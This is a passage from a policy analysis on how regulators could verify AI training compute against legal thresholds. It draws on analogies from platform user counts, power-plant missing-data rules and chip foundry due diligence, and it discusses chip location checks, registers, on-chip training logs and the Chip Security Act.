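The bill would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they were following their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also undergo assessments by private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill defines these assessments as covering the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation. An assessor might come across the compute logs, but the definition does not include checking them. Both classes include only frontier developers, so all of these companies would already have crossed the compute threshold.

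The verifiers would therefore not be examining a developer that had falsely declared itself below the threshold. They would be more useful when a company had acknowledged one frontier model and concealed another, since they would already have access to its staff and some of its records.

The July text would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The Department would have to consider better algorithms, even though these are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers do more with less compute. A higher federal threshold could also affect California, whose Department of Technology must align its recommendations with a federal definition where that suits the purposes of SB 53.

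Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed a revised version, and there are two other proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

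An approval system could make compute much easier to verify if the regulator demanded a calculation before deciding. The developer would then have a reason to produce its records promptly, because its release would depend on them, whereas under SB 53 it loses nothing by delaying. But an approval duty that applied only above a compute threshold would have the same weakness as the state laws, since a developer could avoid it by declaring a lower figure.

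Evaluators inside a company could see records that an outside investigator would struggle to get, such as the software log of which chips ran each job. They would need a legal right to those logs and to the inventory of every site the developer owned or rented. If they were only allowed to test finished models, they might not learn how many chips had trained one. Even with full access to a head office in California, they could miss a cluster that the developer had rented abroad through an intermediary. Comparing the logged chip-hours with the model's parameter and token counts would help reveal the missing cluster.

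### What the state would have to prove

Suppose a large developer says its model took 8 × 10^25 operations, and its chip records are missing. California's Attorney General believes the true figure was above 10^26 and brings a civil suit over the missing transparency report. SB 53 sets special standards of proof for employees who claim retaliation, but none for the compute threshold, so the ordinary civil standard should apply. The state would have to show that the model more likely than not exceeded 10^26 operations.

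That standard suits rough estimates well. Suppose an independent estimate is 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with a 90% range of a factor of three either way, the range for Epoch AI's most precise label. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 10^26 is about 73%. To be 95% sure, the state would need an estimate of 3 × 10^26. The percentage alone wouldn't decide the case, because the developer would offer its own expert and a lower estimate, and a judge might be reluctant to find a violation on statistics alone. But the state would not need to measure the compute to within 30%, or rule out every innocent explanation.

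Evidence about undocumented chips could decide the case. Suppose cloud bills establish 50 million H100-hours. Training would have exceeded 10^26 operations only if utilisation was above 56%, which is near the top of the normal range, so the state would probably lose. If a former employee testified credibly to another 30 million hours on undocumented chips, 35% utilisation would be enough, and the state would have a good case.

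The state could also calculate the training compute without tracing the chips. In an American lawsuit, each side can normally demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. If the developer's files showed 300 billion active parameters and 60 trillion training tokens, the simple formula (6 × parameters × tokens) would give 1.08 × 10^26 operations, regardless of who supplied the chips. The state could also subpoena cloud companies and chip sellers within reach of American courts, whereas the European Commission can demand information about a model only from its developer. A company can't invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination to withhold documents, but an engineer who feared prosecution for an export offence could invoke it to refuse to testify.

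Planning documents might be enough to prove part of the case. Both state laws define a frontier developer partly by how much compute it "intends to use" once it has started training. A budget or email describing a planned run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could help show that the company was a frontier developer and, if it was large, should have published a safety framework. The duty to publish a transparency report is harder to establish this way, because it applies to a model that actually took more than 10^26 operations.

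A missing compute log would not prove much by itself, because neither state law requires developers to keep one. If a developer destroyed its logs after learning of an investigation, however, a court could hold that against it. New York's office could reduce the uncertainty by making a rule on record-keeping, at least for developers that file disclosure statements.

In Korea, the ministry would have to show that a model met the law's 10^26 compute threshold and its other two conditions, on advanced technology and broad risk. A developer with missing chip records could concede the compute threshold and dispute the other two.

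The American process would be much less effective against a developer with no staff, assets or suppliers in the United States. A foreign company could ignore a subpoena, and the state would then have to rely on public estimates and any records kept by American suppliers. Even against a company in San Francisco, the Attorney General would have to weigh the cost of an expert dispute over utilisation and token counts against a penalty of at most $1 million for the missing report.

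## How do other laws treat thresholds that the regulated party measures?

Like compute thresholds, some other legal limits depend on a company's own measurements. Online platforms count their own users, power plants record their own pollution, and chip designers tell the factories that make their chips how powerful the chips are. When a company's figure is missing or can't be trusted, regulators in these fields have mostly made the company bear the consequences, whereas compute laws mostly leave the regulator to bear them.

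### The EU can count every user a platform can't rule out

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has its strictest rules for "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Every year, these platforms must assess the risks they pose to society and undergo outside audits. A user is anyone exposed to the information the platform hosts, even someone who never registers or buys anything.

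Each platform does its own count and publishes it every six months. The European Commission can therefore see figures from platforms below the threshold, whereas developers below the AI Act's threshold don't have to tell it anything.

Zalando, an online fashion retailer in Berlin, published two figures in early 2023. About 83.3 million people a month used its site. But Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other companies, and the threshold covers only people exposed to information from the other sellers. Zalando couldn't easily count them. As Pinsent Masons (2025), a law firm, explains, it used the other sellers' share of sales instead, which was 37%:

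83.3 million × 0.37 ≈ 30.8 million

The Commission rejected this estimate, used the full 83.3 million and designated Zalando as a very large platform. Zalando sued. In September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled for the Commission in *Zalando v Commission* (T-348/23).

The court did not accept a share of sales as a measure of exposure, because a shopper can see a product without buying it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), when Zalando and another company sold the same product, both used one page with the same text and pictures, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing details such as the size. Because Zalando couldn't separate the people who had seen other sellers' information from those who hadn't, the Commission could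 treat all of them as exposed. Zalando could have counted only the exposed users if it had had a reliable way to do so, according to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025).

The court was more tolerant of overestimates than underestimates. According to Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, it reasoned that an overestimate is not a problem for designation, which depends on passing a threshold and not on an exact number, while an underestimate would defeat the purpose of the law. This makes sense for a platform with 100 million users, but it is a weak answer to Zalando, which was either far above or far below the threshold depending on the method.

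Zalando had published the 83.3 million figure itself, so the Commission did not have to guess. A developer would be in a similar position if it knew its total chip-hours but couldn't show which of them went into training. For example, a developer might have used 12 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation and say that half went to training its model and the rest to answering customers' queries. Its training compute is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP if that is true, and up to 1.7 × 10^25 if it isn't. Following *Zalando*, a regulator could count all 12 million hours unless the developer had a reliable way to separate them. The AI Act has no such rule, but the Commission could cite the judgment by analogy. The judgment would be much less useful against a developer with unrecorded chips, because there would be no agreed total to start from.

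Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) reports six grounds, including that the General Court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof. Zalando states on its website that 27 million customers a month are exposed to other sellers' products. It also argues that if customers can't tell its own content from other sellers', everything on the site should legally count as Zalando's. The Court of Justice, the higher court, appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

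Asharq Al-Awsat's *Zalando Turns to EU Top Court in Fight over Online Content Rules* describes Zalando's argument that platforms now have to prove they should never have been designated. This complaint about the burden of proof has some merit. But designation only brings a company under stricter rules, and a court would probably want stronger evidence before letting a regulator fine a company based on a presumption.

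### A general counting method may need a delegated act

The European Commission charges very large platforms an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them, and each platform's share depends on its number of users. For the 2023 fees, the Commission decided that the platforms' own user counts were not comparable, because the platforms had used different methods and data and some had claimed confidentiality. It calculated the numbers itself, using data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached its method to each fee decision.

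TikTok and Meta challenged their fees. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court accepted much of the Commission's approach. The court found that the Commission had good reason to doubt that the platforms' counts were consistent, and could apply one method to all of them. It also found that the Commission could use outside data without first asking the platforms for more, because the fee rules list three sources of information without ranking them.

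The Commission lost because it had attached the method for counting users to individual decisions instead of setting it out in a delegated act. The court considered the user count an essential part of the fee, so the law required a delegated act. Before adopting one, the Commission has to consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament and the Council can then object. The method had avoided that scrutiny. The Commission argued that a detailed method in a delegated act might need updating every year, but the court was not persuaded.

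The General Court annulled the fee decisions for TikTok, Facebook and Instagram but kept them in effect until the Commission replaces them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission’s decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025). The TikTok judgment gives the Commission up to 12 months from the day the judgment "becomes final", although Garot counts the year from the date of the judgment. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act* dates the Commission's appeal in the Meta case to 20 November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert lists a TikTok appeal on the same day. The 12 months have therefore probably not started.

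These rulings are hard to reconcile with *Zalando*, in which the same court held that designation was lawful even though the Commission had never adopted an official counting method. On 9 September 2025, the day before the fee judgments, A&L Goodbody suggested that *Zalando* had reduced the pressure on the Commission to adopt one. Garot argues that the fee judgments effectively require a single method for every use of the count, including designation.

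The fee cases suggest that the Commission could use an outside estimate when it doubts one developer's compute figure. A general rule, such as counting all undocumented chips at 60% utilisation, would be much closer to the method the court rejected, and the Commission would be safer putting it in a delegated act under Article 53(5) of the AI Act. The analogy isn't exact, because the Digital Services Act requires a delegated act for the fee method, while the AI Act only allows one for measuring compute. The Commission has already put one default, the one-third rule for modified models, in non-binding guidelines, and nobody has tested whether it would survive a challenge.

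### American power plants report higher emissions when their data are poor

Large American power plants have monitors in their chimneys that measure sulphur dioxide and other pollutants every hour. Under the federal acid rain programme, a plant needs an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. If a plant could leave out the hours when a monitor was broken, it would need fewer allowances and so would save money by leaving the monitor broken.

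Part 75 of the US federal environmental regulations requires a substitute figure for each hour of missing data. The substitute depends on the length of the gap and on the percentage of operating hours for which the monitor has valid data. The table gives the rules for sulphur dioxide from *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

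| Hours with valid data | Length of gap | Substitute for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
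| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit |

A plant with a reliable monitor loses almost nothing if the monitor fails for an afternoon. For longer gaps, the value the plant fills in depends heavily on how often the monitor has produced valid data. For example, a plant's readings might usually be near 200 parts per million, with a 90th percentile of 260 and a potential maximum of 1,000. The plant would fill a week-long gap with 260 if its monitor had valid data at least 95% of the time, but with 1,000 if the share was below 80%.

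For some missing oxygen readings, a plant has to substitute unusually low values, because less oxygen in the exhaust implies that it burned more fuel. Whether the substitute is high or low, it raises reported emissions.

The regulations also give operators ways to reduce the penalty. A plant with equipment that removes sulphur dioxide can use a lower substitute value if it shows that the equipment was working during the gap. A plant that burns several fuels can keep separate data for each, but if it can't separate the hours when it burned two together, it generally has to use the figures for the dirtier fuel. Under eCFR's *Initial missing data procedures*, a plant with a new monitor and no earlier valid readings has to use the potential maximum.

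The EU's emissions trading system, which makes power plants and factories pay for their carbon dioxide, requires more accurate measurement from the start. Its monitoring regulation (2018/2066) sets tiers of permitted uncertainty, which run from 7.5% down to 1.5% for the amount of fuel burned. The largest emitters normally have to meet the strictest tier. The Commission's 30% margin for compute is 20 times as wide as that 1.5% limit, but fuel is much easier to measure because companies buy it by weight or volume.

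An accredited verifier independent of the operator must check each annual emissions report. If an operator doesn't submit a verified report, the national authority estimates its emissions conservatively, so that the figure is unlikely to be too low. When a chimney monitor misses some hours, the operator fills them in with the average concentration plus two standard deviations. The more a plant's readings vary, the more a gap raises its reported emissions.

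### Chip foundries can't just take a customer's word

A foundry makes chips that other companies design. Whether it needs an export licence for a chip depends partly on the chip's performance, which the designer knows much better than the foundry does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) changed the rules because designers might misstate a chip's performance. Contracts sometimes barred foundries from examining the design files, and performance can be hard to work out even from the files.

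Under the new rule, a foundry has to treat any chip covered by the rule's definition of advanced logic as a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. The rule offers three ways to do this, which WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) summarises:

- A designer that the Bureau has approved or authorised attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
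- The foundry packages the chip itself, in a permitted location, and the number of transistors is low enough.
- An approved packaging company confirms that the number of transistors is low enough.

The Bureau chose transistor counts because the foundry and the packaging company can check them together. Performance is closer to what the government cares about, but only the designer knows it, and a cruder measure that two companies can verify is often more useful. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the change as a move away from relying solely on what designers and end users say.

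The first lists named 24 approved packaging companies and 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent company. The Bureau considered each company's record on export controls, its ownership and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or a parent in China are among those that can't join either list, because the Bureau thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information.

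Other designers, in Taiwan and certain countries that cooperate with the US on export controls, could use a temporary "authorised" status. Foundries must vet them and report their chip orders to the Bureau every quarter. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that, from 13 April 2026, these designers must also apply for approval, and they lose the temporary status 180 days after applying. A designer that applied that day had until 10 October.

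The interim rule took effect in January 2025, and the Bureau can still revise it. In May 2025, the Commerce Department abandoned a companion rule that would have required licences for AI chip exports worldwide, but left this one in place.

A compute law could similarly presume that a model trained on undocumented chips is above the threshold unless an approved cloud company or auditor confirmed the chip-hours. To avoid catching small models, the law would need a first filter that outsiders can check, as the foundry rule has. Cluster size might work, since a cluster of fewer than about 1,300 H100s can't reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days even at full speed.

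Chip-hours are harder to confirm than transistor counts, though, because they have to be recorded at the time, whereas a chip's transistors can still be counted years later. Nvidia's place on the Bureau's list also lets it vouch for its own chips, so the system depends more on the company's reputation and its wish to stay on the list than on its independence. A list of approved cloud companies could have the same problem, since Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also train models, and could end up vouching for their own compute figures.

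### What a default would do to a compute figure

Default values would be simpler to adapt. Suppose a developer declares that it used 5,000 H100s for 60 days (5.184 million seconds) at 35% utilisation. The hardware formula gives:

5,000 × 5.184 × 10^6 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.35 ≈ 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

If half the chips have no usage records, the developer has no evidence that they ran at 35%. A rule modelled on the bottom row of the power-plant table would assign them 60%, about the most that training runs normally achieve:

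- 2,500 documented chips at 35%: 4.5 × 10^24
- 2,500 undocumented chips at 60%: 7.7 × 10^24
- total: 1.2 × 10^25

The model would then be over the EU's threshold. Any default above about 43% would have the same result, so the choice of default would effectively decide this case. Under the formula from the EU's emissions rules, the result would depend on how much the documented chips' daily utilisation varied. If it averaged 35% with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the undocumented chips would be assigned 41%, and the total would be 9.7 × 10^24, below the threshold. With a standard deviation of five points, they would be assigned 45%, and the total would be 1.03 × 10^25, above it.

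A flat 60% default is hard on a developer that accidentally lost a few logs. Raising the default as records get worse, as the power-plant rules do, would avoid that. In the table below, the documented chips average 35%, their 95th-percentile day is 42% and their best day is 45%.

| Chip-hours without records | Utilisation assigned to them | Total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35%, the average | 9.0 × 10^24 |
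| 8% | 42%, the 95th percentile | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| 15% | 45%, the best day | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| 25% | 60% | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 × 10^25 |

In this version, when the share of missing records passes 20%, the assigned utilisation jumps from 45% to 60% and the total rises from 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25. A developer missing 21% of its records would have a strong incentive to dispute the last 1%. A sliding scale would avoid this jump but would be slightly harder to apply.

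### Would it be fair?

The 60% figure is almost certainly wrong for this run. Chips training one model together have to keep pace with each other, so half of them are unlikely to run at 35% while the other half run at 60%. The default is a penalty for not keeping records, and a regulator should say so instead of presenting it as the best estimate.

That charge seems reasonable to me as a matter of policy only when the developer could have avoided it.

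The rule should apply only to training that starts after it comes into force, because a company can't recreate logs from a run that ended last year. A company that can pay for 5,000 H100s can afford to store their logs from then on.

The default should also depend on missing usage logs, not missing invoices, because a second-hand or smuggled chip can have complete logs. A developer's own logs are weaker evidence than readings from a certified chimney monitor, so a regulator would still have to test some of the logs.

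Few developers would be affected. For a developer that declares 35% utilisation, a 60% default would raise the total by at most 71%, even if every record were missing. Such a developer would therefore stay below the EU threshold if it declared less than about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Unfavourable assumptions about the other inputs could inflate the total far more. If nobody knows how long the undocumented chips ran, a regulator applying a strict rule might assume that they ran from the day they arrived until the model's release. Assuming 180 days instead of 60 would raise the total to 2.8 × 10^25. If nobody knows the type of chip either, the regulator might also assume that they were B200s, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. The total would then reach 6.2 × 10^25, nearly seven times the declared figure, which few people would accept as accurate. A regulator would do better to set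 a strict default for utilisation, where the range is well known, and use the best available evidence for time and chip type.

Developers should also be able to rebut the default, as power plants can by showing that their equipment worked. The obvious way is to use the architecture-based estimate. If the model's active parameters and training tokens also give about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer can support the token count with data records and saved copies of the model, the case for assigning 60% is weak. If developers couldn't rebut it, the default could bring them under the systemic-risk rules even when better evidence showed that their models were below the threshold.

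A default encourages record-keeping only if it is higher than the true value. If the default were 43%, a developer whose chips really ran at 50% would gain from losing its logs. With a default of 60%, this would seldom happen. But no default gives a developer a reason to keep logs if it will be above the threshold anyway and has already accepted the duties, so a compute law would still need an ordinary record-keeping requirement.

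### Defaults need a known number of chips

The developer in the example disclosed that it had 2,500 chips without usage records. If it had left them out, it would have declared 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. Including them would bring its total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. A stricter default therefore gives honest developers more reason to keep logs and dishonest ones more reason to hide chips.

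The older laws mostly avoid this problem because someone else already knows what there is to measure. An inspector can count a power plant's chimneys, Zalando had published its total number of users, and a foundry has the chips in its own factory. But the regulator often doesn't know how many diverted chips there are.

Defaults would therefore work best when an outside source, such as a cloud company's bills or records of a direct purchase from Nvidia, establishes the developer's chip count but the usage logs are incomplete. For other developers, a regulator could try to estimate the count from the site's electricity supply. By Epoch AI's formula, 5,000 H100s need about 6.9 megawatts, so a site with 10 megawatts for computing could power roughly 2,300 more. If the regulator assumed that the site had these extra chips and ran them at 60% utilisation for the same 60 days, they would add 7.0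 × 10^24 FLOP to the declared 9.0 × 10^24, for a total of 1.6 × 10^25. The developer could rebut this by letting an inspector see that the extra space was empty. The regulator could not use this method for chips in a building it did not know about.

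## Can chips show where they are and what they have computed?

Nvidia's newest chips can prove their identity, and a server can roughly locate a chip by timing its reply to a signal. But no chip on the market appears to keep a record that would let an inspector confirm how much compute a training run used. Location checks, registers of owners and on-chip logs would each supply a different part of the hardware formula, C = N × L × H × U.

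| Proposal | What it would establish | Terms it would help with | Maturity in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks by timing | That a particular chip is within a certain distance of a known server | A minimum for N, and the chip type behind H | Prototype on H100s; Nvidia offers its own location software |
| Register of chips and owners | Who is responsible for each chip | A maximum for N, if the register is complete | Needs no new technology, but no general register exists |
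| On-chip training logs | Which model a chip was training, and when | L, and the tokens and parameters behind the model | Research designs |

### Timing a chip's reply

A location check uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, which sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends back the result. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

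Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, and a server there gets a reply from it in 2 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 200 kilometres from the server. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,750 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 37 milliseconds.

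A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that indirect routes and network congestion also add delay, so a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be in Shanghai or across town on a bad connection. Combining measurements from several servers narrows the area where the chip could be.

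The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a bill on the subject, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles and expects almost no mistakes about which country a chip is in. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News. Either level of accuracy would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, just across a narrow strait, or one data centre from its neighbour.

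Location verification has matured quickly. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called timing checks the most promising approach, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed locating chips accurately as an unsolved problem. A year later, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* put timing checks two to four years away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes them among ten methods that could be working within about a year, and notes that a basic version already works on H100s.

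For a compute threshold, the check gives a minimum chip count. If a developer declares 3,000 H100s near Frankfurt and 3,000 different chips reply from there, the regulator knows the developer has at least that many. It doesn't know whether the developer has others, or what any of them computed. The check also works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it can't track chips in a warehouse or on a ship.

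*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests showing that many chips are in one place by setting a puzzle that only a large group of chips working side by side could solve in time. This would help identify clusters big enough for a large training run, but the idea is much less developed than timing.

### Registers of chips and owners

In a full register, the manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer, and anyone who resold the chip would report the new owner. An inspector could then compare the register with the chips in a building.

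The Bureau of Industry and Security has only part of this information. Licence applications and export filings give quantities and end users, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show total past shipments, not what a site holds now. But foreign data centres in the Bureau's Data Center Validated End User programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of chip serial numbers and owners, which the Bureau could test by asking owners for randomly chosen chips. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, which would check and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

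If a company has passed 500 of its 5,000 registered chips to others, 30 random requests have about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 50 are gone, reaching 95% takes about 300 requests, which would require a lot of couriers for one company. The method is therefore better at finding large diversions, which are also the ones that matter for a training run.

The register would be weakest where it depends on foreign resellers to report sales. In the Shanghai case, Gigabyte's serial numbers led only to its first customer, in Malaysia. A customer that was diverting chips would be unlikely to report the sale, but it would stay on the register and have to present the chips when asked.

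A complete register would give a maximum for N, but it would not show how the chips were used. If it showed that a developer owned 1,000 H100s, and the developer rented no others, a regulator could rule out a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP, which would need about 1,300 H100s even at full speed.

### Logs that an inspector could read

The idea of an on-chip training log goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model. The design has four steps:

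1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a short fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the code, the data and copies of the model at intermediate stages.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show which run produced each one. Inspectors repeat parts of that run to check that the record is genuine.
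4. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large stock of chips outside the system.

Sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose a site has 20,000 chips, and 3,250 of them took part in an undeclared run. If each of those chips saved at least one fingerprint during the run, inspecting 20 chips at random would give about a 97% chance of finding at least one of them.

The log would also help inspectors get inputs for the architecture-based formula that invoices and location checks can't provide. To explain a fingerprint, the developer has to produce a training record that leads to the fingerprinted weights, and that record includes the token count. An inspector could then apply the formula to tested figures.

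This helps with clusters of mixed origin, because chips training one model together all update the same weights. If only half of them keep logs, the fingerprints must still match the whole run, including the work of the other half. A run that used only chips without logs would leave no fingerprints, so the fourth step of Shavit's design matters as much as the first.

A training run is hard to repeat exactly because small rounding differences usually change the final weights, so inspectors need a tolerance when they compare results.

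Researchers have since concentrated on making the hardware trustworthy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices with stronger physical protection for the key that proves a chip's identity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a strong version of such a device, with a secure processor, would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could trust the chip to follow the rules wherever it was. It also questions whether the H100's protection against reverting to older built-in software is secure enough, so reliable features of this kind may require new chips.

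Training logs still seem a long way off, judging by Avellar and Grunewald's ten methods. Only two concern what chips are used for, and neither uses data from the chip. One compares a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, and the other audits the capacity that cloud companies provide.

### What Nvidia's software records

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that collects some of the same information. It was introduced in 2025 and is mainly for maintenance. An owner installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends Nvidia readings of each chip's power use, temperature, errors and utilisation. Nvidia has published the program's source code and says the program only reads data and can't change the machine's settings.

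The tool works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only the last two support attestation, in which the chip signs evidence of its identity and of the software built into it. Nvidia doesn't explain in its technical description how the tool determines location. Avellar and Grunewald report that the company has been developing a check based on reply times from its own servers.

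On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It said Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not name the chip generations covered or say what would happen to a company that refused.

These records would help an AI regulator more than the chips' location would, because they could show how many chips a site had, what type they were and when they were busy. But they would give only a rough figure for the compute used. Over the usual range of utilisation, 5,000 H100s working for 60 days would perform between 5.1 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The records also don't identify the model. Nvidia built the tool for its customers and for American export audits, so a European regulator would have to get the records from the developer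 or the cloud company.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the US government require checks on exported AI chips. In early December 2026, it was close to passing but was not yet law. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced the House bill on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced one in the Senate.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, and the full House did not vote on it. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), describes the text as the committee's. Accounts differ on how the committee voted. FastDemocracy's bill tracker page, *Chip Security Act*, reproduces the action line from the record, which gives a vote of 42 to 0. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House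 After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. Committees sometimes hold both kinds of vote on the same bill, but the recorded count is the better evidence.

The accounts also disagree about whether the bill requires location tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* repeats a statement from the House's China committee that it does. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that companies would not have to install tracking or remote shutdown features, and that the Commerce Secretary could waive some requirements. CBO supports ZDNet Korea's account, since it lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms, so a company could probably comply without using response times to locate its chips.

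Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published the text as a proposed amendment, which would give the Commerce Department one year to require a mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November, The Korea Times reported that the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

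On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence bill, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks whom Eastland cites in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said that the text had changed little and would come out within days. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the Act still seems to offer a choice of mechanism.

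The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the government to explore location checks, but the Commerce Department appears not to have required them on its own authority. The department's November 2026 rule on remote access relies on licences. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of diversion unusually high.

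Even if the Act passes, it won't provide a way to measure training compute. It would also cover only chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, not chips that an American developer buys and uses at home.

### Objections and replies

Nvidia used to oppose tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* cites the company's earlier statement that it doesn't install "secret tracking devices" in its products. An industry group that includes Nvidia also called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, similarly argued that the tracking proposal was not yet viable and could do more harm than good.

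Nvidia now advertises location verification and plans to make some customers use it, so the claim that tracking is infeasible looks weak. Whether Congress should require it is a separate question, because a company can correct or withdraw its own software much faster than the Commerce Department can amend a rule.

The security objection is harder to dismiss. Nvidia's slogan was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a feature that disables chips outside a permitted area. That addresses the most alarming possibility, but any new channel between a chip and an outside server still needs protection. Nvidia has published the source code, which at least lets customers see what data leaves their machines.

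The privacy risk depends on what the chip reports. A location accurate to 20 or 60 miles reveals little about a data centre that is already visible from space. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a device that could reveal even less, since it measures its distance from a server and reports only that it is in a permitted area. Training logs are far more sensitive, because a developer has to show someone its code and data when an inspector questions a fingerprint. Shavit's design limits this exposure by keeping only fingerprints on the chip.

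Chinese authorities have alleged that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors and kill switches, which the company denies, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. An American law requiring location features would probably deepen that suspicion, whatever the features' code contained. It would also make China less likely to cooperate with a shared register or inspection scheme, and international verification would need that cooperation.

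Cost is a minor objection to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even spread over only 100,000 chips, the highest server estimate would be $125 per chip a year, about 0.4% of the average chip price implied by Megaspeed's imports. CBO expects the Act to cost the Bureau $12 million through 2031, mostly to pay ten more employees. Inspections and random returns would cost more per chip.

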